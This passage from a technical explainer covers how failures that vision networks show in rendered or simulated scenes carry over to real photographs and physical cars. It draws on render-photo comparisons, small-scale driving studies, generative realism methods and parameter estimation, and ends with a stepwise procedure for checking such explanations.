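The formula corrects only for how often each kind of scene occurs. It assumes that renders and photographs of the same scene give the same result, and that θ includes everything that affects the network. Suppose 10% of real drivers wear sunglasses, which the simulator can't render, and the network fails on half of them. The real failure rate is then about 10%, not 5.6%, and turned heads account for only about 6% of the failures. The simulator must also have sampled every kind of scene that occurs in reality, because no weight can make up for scenes it never rendered.

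Another difficulty is that p describes combinations of values. A simulator may choose the head angle and the lamp position independently, while real drivers may turn away from a low sun. If the driver's head is turned in 10% of images and the sun is at the driver's side in 10%, both occur in 1% of images only if they are independent. If a failure needs both, the engineer has to know how often they occur together.

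### Rendered scenes rebuilt with real objects

The most direct way to test for a difference in appearance is to physically build the rendered scene and photograph it. Leclerc and colleagues did this with 3DB, furnishing a studio room and making a matching 3D model. They copied the model's geometry and materials from reference pictures and its lighting from a panoramic photograph. They also collected real objects, such as a bowl, a sandal and a hammer, that they had 3D models of or could scan.

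For each object, they chose five renders that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They placed the real object in roughly the same position, then aligned it more precisely using a phone app that laid the render over the camera view. In 85% of cases, the network either classified both the render and the photograph correctly or got both wrong.

Half of the chosen renders were failures, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. The result is good evidence that most of these failures did not depend on the look of the renders. Agreement was higher for objects with simple, non-metallic surfaces, such as the bowl, the mug and the sandal, than for the hammer and the drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise textures might improve agreement, but say this would need a larger study.

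Some of the disagreement may also come from placing the objects slightly wrong. If the network only just recognised a drill, a shift of a few millimetres might change the result. One could measure this by removing each object, putting it back and photographing it again. How often the network gives the same result for these repeated photographs is a realistic upper limit for the agreement between renders and photographs.

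Even with 85% agreement between renders and photographs, many real failures can go undetected. Suppose the rate is the same for passing and failing renders, and that a network is right on 900 of 1,000 renders. Of the 900 scenes that pass, 135 fail as photographs, and of the 100 that fail, 85 also fail as photographs. Testing on renders therefore finds only 85 of the 220 real failures, or 39%. Most of the real failures are among the passing scenes because there are nine times as many of those as failing ones.

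The rebuilt room excludes the other two parts of the gap, since it contains only what the simulator contains and the researchers chose the scenes. Their results for bowls show how much those parts matter. The network recognised the rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time in an easy pose on a white background, compared with 84% for ImageNet photographs of bowls. Yet the bowl was one of the objects for which renders and matching photographs agreed well. If the same bowl was used in both tests, the low score is due more to that bowl and its bare surroundings than to rendering. An engineer who compared only average accuracy on renders and photographs might have blamed the renderer.

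Leclerc and colleagues name two limitations in the later conference version of their paper. 3DB needs high-quality 3D models, and most of their scenes contain a single object in front of a background. A driver's face is harder to model than a bowl, and a real person can't exactly match the pose and expression of a rendered face.

### The same driving tests on a simulated and a physical car

With small self-driving cars, researchers can repeat whole driving tests both physically and in simulation. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16-scale car and a simulated copy of it on an 11-metre indoor track. They tested three networks that steer from camera images, and corrupted those images during driving in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and reduced contrast, at five strengths each. This made 285 tests with the physical car and 285 in simulation.

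They scored each failure's severity by whether the car returned to the track and how early it left. Severity was the same in the simulator and on the physical car in 58% of the tests, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in the simulator in 15%.

The conditions that cause the failures matter more for an explanation. The following rates, calculated from the published counts for all three networks, include every run in which the car left the track, even briefly.

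| Corruption | Tests in each world | Failures, simulated car | Failures, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather effects | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 33% | 22% |

The most and least harmful conditions were the same in the simulator and on the physical car. But changes in brightness, contrast and saturation ranked below noise and blur in the simulator, while on the physical car they caused more failures than either. An engineer who used the simulated results to decide what to fix first would probably have left sensitivity to these changes until late.

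Stocco and colleagues also added to the camera images a fixed pattern designed to push the steering to one side. The Chauffeur network failed in 8 of 12 such tests in the simulator and in none on the physical car. The researchers think that noise in real images disrupts the pattern, so the pattern may explain failures only on a simulator's clean images.

These comparisons are seriously limited because the researchers trained separate networks on rendered and real images, so a difference in the results may come from the networks rather than the test. The comparisons can show whether a type of network has similar weaknesses on both kinds of image, but not whether an explanation for one particular network transfers from rendered to real images. The corruptions also don't test scene parameters, because they are edits to the image, like the planted blur and noise discussed earlier.

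In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) avoided the first problem by using the same network in every world. They trained it on camera images from about 50 laps of a real track. They also tested a second system that plans a path around obstacles it detects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with light.

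In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections of the track. In the hard one, an obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The researchers ran each scenario in pure simulation, on a small physical car among real obstacles, and in two mixtures of these. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, the physical car moved but received fully simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality setup, it received real sensor data with simulated obstacles blended in. A third scenario used a larger room with a busier background, which the camera network had not been trained on. The table shows how many runs failed.

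| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| LiDAR, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

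The camera network's results in the first two rows show that a cause of failure found in simulation can have no such effect on a real car. In simulation, moving the obstacles from the straights to the bend turned five successes into five failures. By the standards of the earlier tests, this result would have confirmed that obstacles on a bend cause the network to leave the track, but on the physical car they caused no failures.

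In both mixtures, the car's movements were real and the obstacles were simulated. The network failed when the rest of the image was also simulated, and succeeded when it came from the real camera. The simulated track or room therefore seems to have caused the failures, at least in combination with the simulated obstacles.

In the new room, the simulator erred in the opposite direction and missed failures that occurred in reality. The researchers had copied the room's floor and lane markings into the simulator, but they think its unchanging visuals hid the shift that made the network fail in the real room. The evidence is thin because there were only three runs in simulation and three in reality, although mixed reality reproduced all three real failures.

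The study's best-supported explanation is for the LiDAR system's failures on the physical car, because Lambertenghi and colleagues tested it on the car itself. They bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The car then completed all eight runs, up from four of eight. That difference alone could be chance (p ≈ 0.08 by Fisher's exact test), but the distance between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres, which supports the view that faulty detection was the main problem.

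Driving test results also depend on both the vision model and the car's mechanics. For example, the simulated car's left-turn radius was about 45% smaller than the real car's. A head-pose network is easier to test because its output does not move the driver's head.

Researchers who use full-scale driving simulators tend to be cautious about their results. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in CARLA, pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place with the same traffic, which isolates the effect of the alteration. Its developers still do not claim the results transfer directly to real driving.

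### Adding realism with generative models

Many researchers try to make renders look more like photographs. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues count 14 studies that use diffusion models for this and similar purposes, such as generating traffic scenarios. Another 12 use generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from real ones.

Stocco and colleagues used CycleGAN, a model that learns to translate renders into photographs and photographs into renders. It trains on a set of each and doesn't need matching pairs. Training penalises it if an image translated to the other type and back differs too much from the original. Given a render of the track, it produces an image that looks as if the car's real camera had taken it.

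The translation may change the scene but not the recorded parameters, which would make them unreliable for checking an explanation. Suppose a head is turned by 11 degrees, just past the border between "straight" and "turned". If the translation turns it back to 9 degrees, the correct class changes, and the engineer will count a correct output as a failure. The translation can alter lighting even more easily. If most of the photographs show drivers lit from the front, the translation model may learn to brighten the dark side of every face, while the recorded lamp position remains on the left.

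Common measures of realism would not detect whether translating an image had changed a scene parameter. At least 18 of the surveyed studies compare the overall statistics of generated and real images or videos, and a set of faces could score well on such a measure even if every head had moved by two degrees. A better check is to estimate the parameter from the translated image and compare it with the recorded value.

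*Mind the Gap!* contains indirect evidence that translating the images usually left the lane markings in place. Stocco and colleagues labelled each translated image with the car position recorded for the original render, then trained a network on these images to estimate the position. On real photographs, the network's average error was 2.34 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. The error would presumably have been much larger if the translation had often moved the markings. This supports using the translated images to test explanations about the car's position, but it is not evidence about other parameters, such as the direction of the light.

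### Building scenes from photographs

Researchers can also reconstruct a scene from real recordings instead of making a modelled scene look real. Two current methods are neural radiance fields, in which a network learns the colour and density at each point in space, and Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Both fit the scene to photographs taken from several positions and can then render it from new ones. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found six studies that use such methods to make driving tests more realistic.

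A reconstruction of a real driver would include the teeth and the jewellery even if no one thought to model them. But it captures the scene under the original light, with no separate light source for the engineer to adjust. The engineer can move the camera within limits, as well as any objects that someone has separated from the rest of the scene. Changing the light or a facial expression requires further modelling, which may introduce the same errors as an ordinary renderer.

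The 3DB experiment had a simple form of this problem. Scanning a shiny object tends to record reflections as part of its colour, so a highlight stays in place when the object turns or the lamp moves. Leclerc and colleagues had to adjust the surfaces by hand. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies that test autonomous driving, said that Gaussian splatting still has trouble with physical materials, reflections and deformation. Some also described lighting and shadows as costly or difficult to simulate faithfully. Many explanations for head-pose failures refer to these conditions.

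Mixed reality avoids much of this by keeping the real image and simulating only the object under test. In the 2025 driving study, it produced the same number of failures as the physical car in every scenario. But it is expensive, because the researchers needed the real car, the real track and four motion-capture cameras to keep the simulated obstacles in the right place. An engineer could use the same idea to add simulated sunglasses to photographs of drivers, but would have to match the light on the sunglasses to the light in each photograph, which nobody had recorded.

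Ordinary simulators still offer the most control, and they are improving, but even *LychSim* acknowledges a gap between synthetic and real data. The evidence that all these remedies help is uneven. Of the 179 studies in the 2026 survey that try to reduce the gap, 15 don't substantively evaluate whether they succeed. Only 61 of all 235 studies use more than one type of measure, such as both perception accuracy and the car's behaviour. A study that measures only how real the images look can't show whether the system fails for the same reasons on real images.

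### Estimating scene parameters on photographs

An engineer can also test the explanation directly on photographs. Checking whether the network fails on real heads turned by more than 50 degrees requires knowing the head's angle in each photograph. If nobody measured the angle, a program has to estimate it.

Stocco and colleagues needed such a program because their physical car did not record its position on the track. They assigned positions from −2 to 2, with 0 in the middle of the road and ±2 at its borders. To test their estimator, they placed the car by hand at five positions and collected 6,638 real images. The average error ranged from 1.58 to 2.98 centimetres. They had trained CycleGAN on almost the same number of real images, 6,639. If the two sets overlap, the error on new images may be somewhat larger.

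The error was largest at the outer edge of the track, where it averaged 0.26 on the researchers' scale. A car counted as off the road beyond 2.22, which is only 0.22 from the border and so less than the average error. The estimates therefore work well for comparing typical paths but are unreliable for deciding whether a car at the edge has failed.

For rare conditions, even a very accurate estimator can make a true explanation look weak. In the earlier example of 1,000 real images, 10 heads are turned by more than 50 degrees, and the network fails on 60% of these and 5% of the rest. If the estimator finds all 10 but also wrongly includes 1% of the others, it labels about 20 heads as turned. The network fails on 6 of the 10 truly turned heads and on average 0.5 of the 10 others, so the measured failure rate for turned heads is about 33% instead of 60%.

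The estimator may also err on the same images as the network. If deep shadow causes errors in both, the estimator may report large angles for shadowed faces that look straight ahead. The network will fail on many of these, and the engineer will blame the angle for failures caused by the shadow. Testing the estimator separately on dark and bright faces, using photographs with known angles, would reveal this.

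Measuring the parameter while taking the photograph is safer. The motion-capture system in the 2025 study had an average error of 0.4 millimetres when measuring a known distance of 240 millimetres. Neither this system nor BIWI, which supplies head angles, records the lighting, but someone who sets up a lamp in a test car can write down its position.

### From a confirmed explanation to a test on photographs

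Suppose simulator tests have confirmed that a lamp at the far left makes the head-pose network fail. An engineer can check whether this also holds for photographs with the following steps, most of which have at least a partial precedent.

1. Write the explanation down as a prediction before looking at the photographs, with a numerical range and a definition of failure. For example, the network will misclassify at least twice as many faces when the lamp is more than 60 degrees to the left as when it is in front. The network must be the one that failed in the simulator. The 2025 driving study used the same network throughout, while *Mind the Gap!* did not.

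2. Find out the parameter values for the photographs, by measurement if possible. Otherwise, estimate them and test the estimator on photographs with known values, as Stocco and colleagues did for the position of their car.

3. Compare the failure rates inside and outside the range, with the other parameters similar in both groups. SEDE's developers could have done this for head angles but did not report it.

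4. Stage the intervention with real people. The engineer photographs a driver with the lamp on the left and again with the lamp in front, and includes the same control as in the simulator, a move that keeps the lamp on the left. Several photographs at each position reduce the influence of blinks and small movements. Leclerc and colleagues carried out part of this step when they rebuilt rendered scenes, but they photographed separate scenes and did not isolate a single parameter. Lambertenghi and colleagues came closer when they gave the physical car the true positions of the obstacles.

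5. Examine the real failures that the explanation does not cover. If they have something in common that the simulator can't render, someone has to add it to the simulator or test it with photographs alone. The clusters that SEDE could not reproduce are a starting point for this.

6. Estimate how often the condition occurs in real use and apply the weighting formula, preferably to failure rates from photographs. The physical tests described here used scenes that the researchers had chosen, so they don't provide these frequencies. A carmaker would need recordings from ordinary driving.

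Steps 3 and 4 take very different amounts of time when the condition is rare. If the network fails on 60% of images with the condition and 5% of those without it, 20 photographs of each kind are usually enough to show the difference. But if the condition occurs in 1% of ordinary driving images, finding 20 examples by chance requires about 2,000 independent images, while staging them takes an afternoon.
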